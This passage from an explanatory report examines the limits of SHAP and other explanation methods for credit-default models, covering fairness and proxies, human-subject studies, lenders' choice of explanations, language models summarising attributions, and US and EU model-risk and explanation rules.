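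Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but replacing v(S), the model's average output, with a test that returns 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. The joint application then gets a score of 1 and the late payment gets 0. They compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, and the average rank-biased overlap ranged from 0 to 0.84. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which is too strong a claim for the datasets at the upper end of that range.

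For default models, their version requires the lender to decide first how large a shift in predicted probability counts as a different prediction, because almost any feature can shift it slightly. The scores also don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the risk.

### Counterfactual explanations and causal Shapley values

A counterfactual explanation answers the applicant's question more directly. It describes a record as close as possible to hers that would get a different decision, such as "with utilisation of 45%, you would have been approved". *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) calls this the standard machine-learning approach to helping people understand decisions and change future ones. The lender finds the record by running the model, so the statement is true of that model and involves no averaging over references.

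Using it as advice requires further assumptions. Someone has to decide what "close" means, for example whether repaying £2,000 is a smaller change than waiting six months. The other features must also stay the same. If the applicant clears her cards with a new personal loan, her utilisation falls, but the loan adds an enquiry and another debt to her record. The lender must still be using the same model and cutoff when she reapplies.

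Following the advice may also not make her any more likely to repay. In the cash-withdrawal example, when a borrower with an unstable job stops withdrawing cash, her predicted risk of default falls from 17% to 7%, below a cutoff of 8%, but her actual risk is still 25%. Once enough borrowers do the same, a retrained model will give withdrawals less weight, and the advice will stop working.

Causal Shapley values replace v(S) with the average output when someone sets the features in S to the applicant's values and lets the consequences for other features follow:

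v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Suppose a model adds 1.0 to the log-odds for high utilisation and ignores income. Half of borrowers have low incomes, and 70% of them have high utilisation, compared with 30% of the rest. For an applicant with a low income and high utilisation, the attributions depend on what the analyst believes about the link:

| Assumption | Income | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
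| Low income pushes utilisation up | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Something else, such as illness, affects both | 0 | 0.5 |

Both assumptions fit the same data, so the data can't show which attributions are right. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argued in 2020 that fixing the mathematical problems of Shapley-based importance creates this need for causal reasoning. Even with the right assumption, causal Shapley values explain the model's prediction, not what makes borrowers default.

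### Whether the refusal was a mistake

Some applicants don't want to change anything, because they believe the lender was wrong to refuse them. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that popular explanation methods can't determine whether a refusal was mistaken. They count a refusal as mistaken if the true probability of default, given the applicant's correct features, is on the approval side of the lender's own cutoff.

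They assume that the applicant's intuition is sound and consider what she could prove with it. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances, and she rightly believes that it should reduce them. If LIME fits the model closely enough, the model must be wrong somewhere near her record, but its prediction for her could still be correct. Or suppose a counterfactual shows that an almost identical applicant would get the loan, and the two deserve the same decision. One of the decisions must be wrong, but the mistake could be approving the other applicant.

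The proof for LIME requires all the artificial applicants to lie within a small neighbourhood. Standard LIME includes distant ones and only gives them less weight, so in practice it may not support even the weaker conclusion.

The theorems cover LIME, counterfactuals and Anchors (a method that finds if-then rules), but not SHAP. The conclusion still applies to SHAP, because its attributions are computed without loan outcomes and so can't show whether a prediction was right.

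Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence:

- **Conflicting models.** If 30 of 100 equally well-supported models would approve the applicant, a model drawn at random has at least a 30% chance of deciding her case wrongly.
- **Incorrect data.** The applicant shows that a feature value is wrong, and the model approves her once the lender corrects it.
- **Missing evidence.** She supplies information the model never used, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job, that changes the estimate of her risk.

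The 30% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it applies only before anyone knows which model the lender will get. If refusal is the correct decision, the 30 approving models are wrong. Disagreement between models is a good reason for a person to review the applicant's case, but it doesn't show that she should get the loan. Incorrect data is stronger evidence that the refusal was wrong, provided the model itself is sound.

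The argument therefore shows that an explanation doesn't prove a mistake. But an explanation can still be a starting point for contesting a refusal, as Freiesleben and colleagues accept. If a notice names a late payment that an applicant never made, she knows which record to dispute.

### A protected trait with no importance

The claim that a model can't discriminate if a protected trait has no importance also depends on two assumptions: that a zero attribution means the model doesn't use the trait, and that a model that doesn't use the trait treats the groups alike.

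A feature with zero importance may still matter to the model, as the joint application did above. *Null importance* (2026) describes the guarantee as one-way, since it ensures only that an unused feature gets zero. Usually, though, the model doesn't receive the trait because the lender has removed it from the data. The problem then comes from proxies, which are features that carry information about the trait.

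Suppose a lender gets 1,000 applications from people born in the country and 1,000 from recent immigrants. Among them, 200 of the native-born applicants and 600 of the immigrants have a short credit history. The model uses only the length of credit history. Applicants with short histories have a default rate of 9%, above the cutoff of 8%, so the lender refuses all 800 of them. It approves 80% of the native-born applicants and 40% of the immigrants.

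SHAP with independent draws gives immigrant status exactly zero because the model doesn't use it. With conditional draws, status would get some of the credit. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also notes that conditional draws don't guarantee a zero for an unused feature. A nonzero value can alert an auditor to a proxy, but it doesn't measure how differently the groups fare.

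The disparate-impact ratio measures that directly:

ratio = approval rate of the disadvantaged group / approval rate of the comparison group

Here the ratio is 40% / 80%, or 0.5. A common rule of thumb, borrowed from US employment guidelines, is that a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

Data from a real lender show the same pattern. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, studied 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, with a twelve-month default rate of 15.2%. The models excluded sensitive attributes, and the comparison concerned a subgroup that Alcarva defines by ethnic and socioeconomic disadvantage:

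| Model | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |

A ratio of 0.58 means that if the network approved 60% of the comparison group, it would approve about 35% of the disadvantaged group. Neither model received ethnicity as an input, so no attribution method could have ranked it. The logistic regression also shows that a readable model can produce large disparities.

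Different default rates could explain part of such a gap. Alcarva therefore also reports the equal-opportunity difference, which compares how often the model gives a favourable prediction to people in each group who repay. For the logistic regression it was −0.165, meaning that borrowers in the subgroup who repaid got a favourable prediction 16.5 percentage points less often. Differences in repayment therefore can't account for the whole gap.

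Alcarva reduced the disparity with a modest loss of accuracy. Reweighing, which changes how much each past loan counts in training, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 0.011. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict an applicant's group from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first model when the second is correct. It gave a ratio of 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765. These results come from one lender, so the loss of accuracy could be larger elsewhere. Both methods also need data on group membership, which a lender won't have if it has never collected it.

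Neither a low ratio nor a zero attribution settles by itself whether there is discrimination. A discussion paper from the French banking and insurance supervisor (ACPR, 2026) separates disparity from discrimination, because calling something discrimination requires a judgement about norms and context. In the example with short credit histories, that judgement might depend on each group's default rate, which can differ without changing the model, the attributions or the ratio of 0.5. If 9% of short-history applicants default among both the native-born and immigrants, the lender can argue that it is responding to risk. If the rates are 15% for the native-born and 7% for immigrants, the combined rate is still 9%, but the lender is refusing 600 immigrants whose own default rate is below its cutoff.

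## How rankings mislead lenders and supervisors

Feature rankings can mislead experts as well as beginners. In experiments, data scientists overlooked errors that were visible in SHAP plots, and lay people followed a loan model's wrong advice more often when explanations came with it. Even a careful reader can be misled if the lender chose which explanation to show. A supervisor can avoid this by testing the model directly or asking for a summary designed around a specific concern.

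### Data scientists reading SHAP plots

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether eleven data scientists at a large technology company could use explanation plots to find problems in a model. The model predicted whether Americans in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000, a task outside credit. Some participants used SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model. The others used plots of a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature and needs no separate explainer.

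The researchers planted common mistakes in the data. For example, they set the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, as a developer might when filling in missing values. The predictions then jumped at age 38, but only 4 of the 11 participants noticed anything suspicious. One saw the jump, couldn't explain it, and decided it made sense because the plot showed it. On average, participants spotted 2.5 of the 6 problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

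In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but their ratings of whether it was ready to deploy didn't differ significantly from the others'. Across all groups, about two thirds considered it ready. Participants who saw SHAP plots answered factual questions about the plots less accurately than those who saw GAM plots.

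The study shows that people who work with such models can fail to notice that a ranking is nonsensical, but it doesn't show how often a bank would approve a faulty model. The survey participants couldn't explore the data themselves, and their answers had no consequences, whereas a bank's validator has more time and is accountable for the result.

### Lay people judging loan applications

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment on loan decisions with 306 people recruited online, most with no background in machine learning. Each participant judged ten applications, first alone and then after seeing an AI model's advice. One group got only the advice. Others could also consult explanations, either on a dashboard or through a chat with fixed menus. The explanations included SHAP rankings, the smallest change that would reverse the prediction,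 and a tool for trying different feature values.

| | Advice only | Dashboard | Menu chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that matched the AI's advice | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% |
| Held firm when they were right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% |

Explanations made people agree with the model more often, but the differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant. Participants who saw explanations corrected more of their own mistakes but gave up more of their correct answers. The model was right on 70% of the applications, so someone who always followed it would have done better than the average participant in any group. But a lender that asks a person to review a model's decisions wants that person to catch the model's errors, and people with explanations did this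 about half as often as people without them.

This experiment can't isolate the effect of SHAP, because participants had five kinds of explanation. Loan officers might also resist bad advice better than lay people do. Each participant saw only about three applications on which the model was wrong, so the figures for how often participants resisted bad advice are less precise than the others.

A refused applicant needs to notice when the decision about her is wrong. In an online experiment reported in *Credit where credit is due* (2025), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority tested whether people can do this. Participants judged credit decisions in which either the algorithm had used incorrect data or its decision logic was flawed. According to *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by the Australian trade body AFIA, a list of the data used made it harder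 to spot incorrect inputs but easier to challenge flawed logic.

A list of data isn't a feature ranking, so the result may not carry over to SHAP, but it does show that an explanation can help with one kind of error and hinder with another. The FCA advises firms to test explanations by what people do with them, rather than relying on what people say about them. This matters because, in the AFIA's account, transparency raised people's confidence even though extra information sometimes made it harder for them to challenge mistakes.

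### When the lender chooses the explanation

A reader who avoids all these mistakes still depends on whoever produced the ranking. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that such explanations can't settle a dispute between a lender and a refused applicant. Their argument has three premises:

1. The lender has an interest in what the explanation shows.
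2. The lender can choose among many defensible explanations of the same decision.
3. Nothing independent of those choices shows which explanation is correct.

People want different things from an explanation in a dispute than in cooperative work. A developer debugging her own model wants the most informative explanation. A lender knows that an applicant might use the explanation to challenge its decision, so it has a reason to prefer one that is hard to contest. Lenders can also manipulate explanations to hide how a model behaves.

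This premise is weaker when the reader is a supervisor. Bordt and colleagues point out that people have more reason to explain themselves honestly when they expect to deal with each other again. A bank may never deal with a refused applicant again, but it will deal with its supervisor, who can penalise it for being misleading. Some conflict remains, because a bank may benefit from a model that understates risk and lets it lend more against the same capital.

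Bordt and colleagues show that a lender can influence an explanation through its choice of explanation method, settings, reference data and the model itself. On German Credit, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. When they compared a boosted-tree model with a logistic regression, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the first also worked for the second. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that routine data preparation, such as how a developer encodes categories, can also change SHAP attributions.

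A supervisor can remove much of this freedom by specifying the explanation method, how it removes features, and the reference group before the lender calculates anything. The lender can still choose among equally accurate models with different rankings, but the ranking will at least describe the model the lender uses.

The third premise is that there is no true explanation to compare SHAP and LIME explanations with. Tests can rule out a method whose output doesn't depend on the model, but they can't show whether SHAP or LIME is "more correct", because the two measure different things. Inspecting the attributions more closely may not help. On a breast cancer dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier properly, with 96% accuracy, and another on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart.

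A supervisor with direct access to a lender's model can test specific claims about its output. If the lender says an applicant would have been approved without the late payment, the supervisor can remove that payment from the applicant's record and see what the model predicts. The supervisor cannot independently test a claim that late payments were the main reason for a rejection, because the answer depends on what the applicant is compared with.

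Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that a supervisor with this access no longer needs the lender's explanations. To test for discrimination, for instance, it can run its own set of applicants through the model and compare approval rates, which is more reliable than looking for a protected trait in a ranking.

Explanations can still help a supervisor decide what to test. A model with 500 features has 124,750 pairs of features that might interact, too many to examine one by one. The supervisor can calculate its own ranking to choose where to start, then use direct tests to confirm or rule out a suspected interaction. Bordt and colleagues accept that such tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as the supervisor designs them. They also warn that a thorough examination takes considerable staff and resources, even when the lender hands over all its code and data.

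The argument applies most strongly to the applicant, who usually can't query the model or choose the reference group, and who sees only the explanation the lender selected.

### Regulating a model through a summary

If a regulator can't examine every part of a complex model, it has to decide which parts to look at. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, study this choice with an economic model. A lender chooses a prediction function f, which is too complex for the regulator to take in. The regulator sees only a linear regression of the predictions on a few features, S:

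β = the coefficients that minimise E[ (f(x) − x_S·β)² ]

The regulator can require particular values for these coefficients, and the lender is free to choose everything else. If the lender wants the most accurate predictions, it will use:

f(x) = x_S·β_regulator + r_lender(x)

The last term is the part of the lender's preferred model that the regression doesn't capture, so the regulator controls only the part that its summary measures.

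Suppose a model uses two features: a past default, which half of borrowers have, and a home-equity credit line, which 30% have. The credit line signals lower risk in normal times but higher risk in a recession. The lender cares mostly about normal times and the regulator about recessions, so they disagree about how to treat it. If both features have equally large effects, the past default explains more of the variation in predictions because borrowers are more evenly split on it. A summary that names only the most important feature would therefore show the past default, and the lender could treat the credit line as it likes.

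Blattner, Nelson and Spiess call a summary of the main drivers "agnostic", because it doesn't depend on what the regulator is worried about. They prove that the regulator does better with a "targeted" summary, which uses the features that best explain the difference between the two preferred models:

S = the features that minimise E[ (f_lender(x) − f_regulator(x) − x_S·β)² ]

For a regulator that wants smaller gaps between groups, the relevant features are those that best predict group membership, even if they contribute little to predicting default.

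They tested this on about 300,000 American credit bureau files with 518 variables. The complex models were boosted trees, and each summary used five features. The lender approved anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%. The gaps below show how much higher the figures were for non-minority applicants, in percentage points:

| Model | Approval gap | Gap in average predicted repayment | Mean squared error |
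|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, agnostic summary | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple five-feature model preferred by the regulator | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

The targeted summary removed the approval gap, and the model remained more accurate than the simple one. But average predictions still differed by 4.0 points, so a gap could reappear at another cutoff, or in interest rates if the lender bases them on the score.

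The agnostic summary did almost as well as the targeted one when the regulator was concerned about a recession. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess modeled this concern by assuming that a group of recently rejected applicants would all repay in good times and all default in bad times. The agnostic summary reduced the squared error in bad times from 0.178 to 0.156, which was 96% of the improvement from the targeted summary. A summary of the main drivers can therefore serve a regulator well when those drivers also account for most of its disagreement with the lender, but a targeted test is better when the disagreement concerns minor features.

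The theory also implies that a regulator should insist on a simple model only if its disagreement with the lender is harder to describe with a few features than its own preferred model is. If the two differ only in which borrowers they care about most, the regulator has no reason to constrain a flexible model, because with enough data such a model can predict accurately for every type of borrower.

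These results don't show that regulators benefit from reading SHAP rankings. In the model, the regulator uses a regression instead of SHAP, knows how features relate to repayment, and sets coefficients that the lender must match. To choose which features to target for group gaps, the regulator also needs data on group membership, which the study estimated from names and addresses.

### Language models that explain credit decisions

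Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) report in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* that some financial institutions are trying out language models that turn SHAP values into prose for call-centre staff, relationship managers or compliance officers. They warn that the text may be plausible without being faithful to the credit model.

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested three language models on LendingClub loans with 24 features. They first gave the models the correct feature ranking and asked them to return it as a list. Of 3,000 answers, 2,999 matched the ranking exactly. In the other, the language model changed "delinquencies in past 2 years" to "past 2 months".

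The researchers then withheld the ranking and asked for the four most important features, given the borrower's data and the predicted probability of default. For an XGBoost model, the average share of the true top four that each language model found was:

| Language model | No examples | Two worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 20% |

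Random guessing would find 17% on average. The prompt even included whether the borrower eventually defaulted, which a lender wouldn't know when deciding on an application.

Newer language models may guess feature rankings more accurately, but a borrower's data and predicted probability of default don't determine the ranking, because two credit models can give her the same probability for different reasons. A language model would also need either access to the credit model, so that it could run SHAP itself, or attributions that the lender had already calculated.

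Giving a language model the correct ranking doesn't guarantee accurate prose either. Geng and colleagues asked only for lists, so their near-perfect result doesn't cover statements about direction or cause. For the applicant described at the beginning, the largest attributions were a short credit history (+0.8), high utilisation (+0.6) and no late payments (−0.5). A language model might write that her short history, high utilisation and late payments all raised her risk. The features would be in the right order, but she has no late payments, and their absence lowered her risk.

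Readers may not catch such errors. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, another group could question a chatbot built on GPT-4 with access to the same five kinds of explanation. When these participants were right and the AI's advice was wrong, they kept their own answer 11% of the time, compared with 29% for the dashboard group. The features they named as most important to their decisions also matched the SHAP ranking less well than those named by the other groups with explanations.

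A lender can reduce the risk by having a program check each generated explanation against the stored attributions, including the sign of every feature it mentions. This would catch the false statement about late payments, but not a mistake in the attributions.

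## What bank supervisors and courts require of an explanation

Bank supervisors want evidence that a default model is sound and that the bank can control it, while courts want an applicant who is refused credit to understand the decision well enough to challenge it. A SHAP ranking helps meet both requirements but is probably not enough on its own.

### Model risk management

Model risk is the risk of harm from a model that is wrong or that people use wrongly. Banks manage it by designing models soundly, having them checked by people who didn't build them, and monitoring them in use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found these tasks in all the official guidelines they reviewed, which came from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Only a couple of the guidelines mention explainability by name, but many of their provisions depend on it. For example, many expect a bank's board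 to understand its models well enough to challenge them.

To show that a model's design is sound, developers have to document its theory, assumptions and limitations. A global ranking can show that the model relies on inputs with a plausible link to repayment. It can't justify choices made before training, such as which past loans to use. If the bank trained the model only on loans it had approved, the model may predict poorly for the kind of applicant it used to refuse, and the ranking won't show whether it does.

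Validators should compute their own ranking with a reference group they have chosen, which may expose an error in the developers' code or a convenient choice of reference. But they also have to compare predictions with outcomes, which SHAP never uses. Suppose a model gives each of 2,000 borrowers a 5% probability of default. It predicts 100 defaults, and if borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 9.7. If 130 borrowers default, the result is three standard deviations too high, and the validator should question the model however sensible its ranking looks. (In a recession many borrowers default together, so a gap of 30 would be less surprising.)

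In monitoring, a ranking is most useful after another test has flagged a possible problem. If the model and the reference stay fixed, the change in the average prediction equals the sum of the signed changes in the average attributions. For example, if applicants' average log-odds rise by 0.31, the bank might find that utilisation accounts for +0.25, recent enquiries for +0.08 and income for −0.02. This shows which features account for the rise in predicted risk, but not whether actual risk has risen.

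Models from outside suppliers are harder for banks to check. The US guidance of 2011 let banks rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking for these models, whereas the Emirati central bank requires banks to treat a supplier's model as unfit if they don't fully understand it. A bank can rank the features of a supplier's model with KernelSHAP, but the ranking won't show which loans the supplier trained the model on.

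### The US guidance since April 2026

On 17 April 2026, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that had shaped model risk management at US banks. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

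The new model risk management guidance sets no enforceable standards, and "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", according to an FDIC statement quoted in regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). The guidance therefore can't require a bank to produce a SHAP ranking. A separate law still requires lenders to give refused applicants accurate reasons.

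At the same time, the OCC (2026) withdrew its handbook on model risk and its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the OCC had wanted, in that handbook, an assessment of whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. Their September 2025 survey of guidelines predates these withdrawals, so its US entries are now out of date.

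Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the OCC still lists lack of explainability as a challenge of advanced AI. The three agencies plan to ask for information on how banks manage the model risk of AI, and more guidance may follow.

### A proposal to accept less explainable models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who wrote their paper for the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, list five limitations of explanation methods. The credit examples here are illustrations:

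| Limitation | Meaning | Example in credit |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The explanation may not reflect how the model reached its output | LIME fits a straight line through a sharp threshold |
| Instability | Small changes in the data can change the explanation drastically | Rounding an applicant's income reorders her reasons |
| Inability to generalise | The explanation may not hold for a wider population | A bank applies a ranking from card customers to mortgage applicants |
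| No ground truth | No accepted measure shows whether an explanation is correct or complete | SHAP and LIME disagree, and no test settles which is right |
| Misleading interpretations | A misleading explanation can look plausible | A sensible-looking ranking hides a proxy for ethnicity |

These limitations don't affect every method equally. Exact SHAP values with independent draws and a stated reference are an accurate answer to a narrow question, so the last two limitations are their main problems. More sampling reduces the noise in KernelSHAP, but it doesn't determine which reference a supervisor should use.

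Existing guidelines also expect banks to check riskier models more closely. A model that is hard to explain is likely to count as riskier, so banks have to provide the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors first ask banks to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in various scenarios. Supervisors could then accept a model that falls short of the explainability standard, provided the shortfall is limited and the model performs clearly and significantly better. The bank would need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, closer human oversight and automatic "circuit breakers" that halt the model in extreme conditions. If a failure could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank would also have to be ready to stop using the model quickly.

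The safeguards are weaker for default models than they may appear. Because defaults can take a year to show, a circuit breaker would have to react to early arrears or to changes in the applicant pool. Stability tests don't check whether an explanation accurately reflects the model. Human oversight may also catch fewer errors than supervisors hope. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, lay people resisted wrong advice less often when they had explanations.

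The proposal is stricter for models that set capital, because a model that understates risk can leave a bank short of capital. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex models only for certain risks and exposures, or applying a tighter output floor. The floor in Basel III, the international capital standard, keeps a bank's modelled risk-weighted assets at or above 72.5% of the figure from the standard formulas.

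The floor applies to a bank's total, but a single portfolio can show how it works. Suppose the standard formula gives risk-weighted assets of £100 million and the bank's model gives £60 million. The 72.5% floor raises the model's figure to £72.5 million, so at a capital requirement of 8% the bank holds £5.8 million instead of £4.8 million. An 85% floor for hard-to-explain models would raise this to £6.8 million. A floor is useful because it limits the damage from a faulty model even if nobody can find the fault.

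### The OCC's framework and its critics

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November, is a framework for examiners who assess how banks use AI, including in credit decisions. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI in general. The framework creates no enforceable requirements. It ties the strength of a bank's controls to the consequences of failure rather than to how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may need tighter control than a sophisticated model that helps to draft internal documents. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider when it classifies a use of AI by risk.

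The OCC explains in a footnote that the April guidance covers AI that neither generates content nor acts as an agent, and that the framework applies more to AI that does either. Boosted trees that only calculate a probability of default therefore fall mainly under the April guidance, even though the framework mentions credit decisions. The framework would be more relevant to a language model that turns SHAP values into denial letters.

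Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, criticised the framework later that month. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group objects that the OCC doesn't address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and that it leaves banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. In a separate report, Better Markets called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models.

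US law already entitles refused applicants to reasons, and the framework does not change banks' legal duties. Audits would probably add more than a second guarantee of reasons, because applicants cannot check whether the reasons they receive accurately describe the model.

Better Markets also argues, with some justification, that the OCC is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. The OCC tells examiners not to treat it as one and doesn't require banks to set a separate AI risk appetite, the level of risk they are willing to take. Yet according to Morrison Foerster's summary, a board and senior managers may set one. These statements don't strictly conflict, since the second is optional, but a bank could reasonably wonder what its examiner will expect. The optional wording also underlies another complaint, that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers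 are ultimately responsible for AI risks.

### The Federal Reserve and Colorado

In November 2026, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A SHAP ranking would show a lender how heavily its model uses rent history, but not whether rent history acts as a proxy.

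Michelle Bowman, who leads supervision at the Federal Reserve, is more permissive than Barr, so his warning doesn't mean that new rules are coming. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman* that in July she wanted banks to decide for themselves how best to use new technologies.

Colorado's amended AI law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will go further than the federal agencies by letting refused customers see and correct the data that AI used. If a model has several hundred features, few people would check them all, and a ranking could suggest where to start. But an error can matter even if the feature has an attribution of zero. Suppose a bank compares an applicant with a reference borrower who earns £30,000, and her record also shows £30,000 when she earns £55,000. Her income gets an attribution of zero because the two recorded values match, although correcting it might get her the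 loan.

### The EU court's test

In the leading European case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer insufficiently creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. The customer asked for this information, and the agency argued that trade secrecy protected its method.

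In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. A company cannot meet this requirement by simply handing over a complex formula or by describing every step in detail. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

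The duty applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. But in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the same court had held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The agency may therefore still have the duty even when a loan officer signs the refusal.

A SHAP ranking alone would probably fail the court's test. For the applicant in the first example, it would list length of credit history, utilisation and late payments, in that order. She could understand the list, and it would name inputs the model used. But she wouldn't learn that her clean payment record had helped her, or that the lender had compared her with a typical applicant. She also couldn't tell how different data would have changed the result, since even exact attributions don't reliably show that.

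A lender could build an adequate explanation around the ranking. It could state which way each factor counted, give the applicant's value beside the reference value, and rerun the model with changed data. For example, it could tell her that her 85% utilisation counted against her compared with a typical 35%, and that she would have passed with utilisation below 50%. The 50% threshold is closest to what the court suggested, and it comes from rerunning the model, not from SHAP. The court neither required nor excluded any particular method, so national courts will have to judge whether a given explanation is good enough.

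The EU test requires more content in an explanation than the US rule, which lets a lender name a factor without saying how it affected the decision.

### The AI Act and capital models

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Providers must document these systems, manage their risks and make them transparent enough for a lender to interpret the output. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring.

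The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. The lender must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if the decision wasn't fully automated, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. A ranking comes closer to meeting this standard, because "main elements" resembles a list of principal reasons. It would still leave out the system's role, such as whether a low score led to automatic refusal or only to a review.

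EU rules require risk estimates from models that set capital to be plausible and intuitive. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a warning from the Dutch supervisors that AI can produce unintuitive results that turn out to be more accurate. In a 2021 discussion paper, the European Banking Authority recommended that banks using machine learning analyse how each input relates to the output with other inputs held constant, and how much weight each input has overall. It also recommended that they check that each relationship makes economic sense and summarise the model in plain terms. Of these, a global SHAP ranking supplies only the overall weights. In its 2023 follow-up report, the authority asked banks to balance performance against explainability by avoiding unnecessary complexity.

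Banks have a financial reason to prefer more complex models. In 2021, Andrés Alonso and José Manuel Carbó of the Banco de España estimated, using data from a large Spanish bank, that a bank could reduce its capital requirements by 12.4% to 17% by calculating them with XGBoost instead of a simpler regression.

### Interpretable models instead of explanations

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that lenders and others who make high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black-box models and use interpretable ones instead. She reasoned that a separate explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. If it matches the model for 90% of applicants, it is wrong for the other 10%. She also disputed that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially for data with meaningful features, such as a credit file. In FICO's 2018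 contest on home-equity credit lines, her team submitted an interpretable model and reported that it was about as accurate as the black boxes they had tried.

Her first argument works better against LIME, whose simple substitute for the model can be wrong, than against SHAP, because exact SHAP values don't imitate the model. They can be correct and still leave out what the reader needs, a different problem that an interpretable model also reduces.

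The evidence on accuracy depends on which models are compared. In Alcarva's data, for every 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, the neural network would rank about 58 more correctly than the logistic regression. The simple five-feature model that Blattner, Nelson and Spiess tested had a squared error 22% higher than that of unconstrained boosted trees. But a plain regression and a limit of five features are severe restrictions, and a lender could instead use boosted trees with constraints or a generalised additive model. Alonso and Carbó found that machine learning beat logistic regression, but that more complex algorithms didn't necessarily predict better than simpler ones. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2025 study that constrained models during training to improve both prediction and interpretability.

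Any loss of accuracy would affect applicants as well as lenders. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) lists fewer mistaken denials and fewer loans to people who can't repay among the benefits of better risk assessment.

The other reply to Rudin is that people may need a summary even of a model they can read. Suppose a logistic regression uses three closely related measures of utilisation, and the lender trains it on two samples of loans:

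| Feature | Weight, first sample | Weight, second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation this month | +1.1 | +0.4 |
| Three-month average | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Twelve-month average | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Total | +0.8 | +0.8 |

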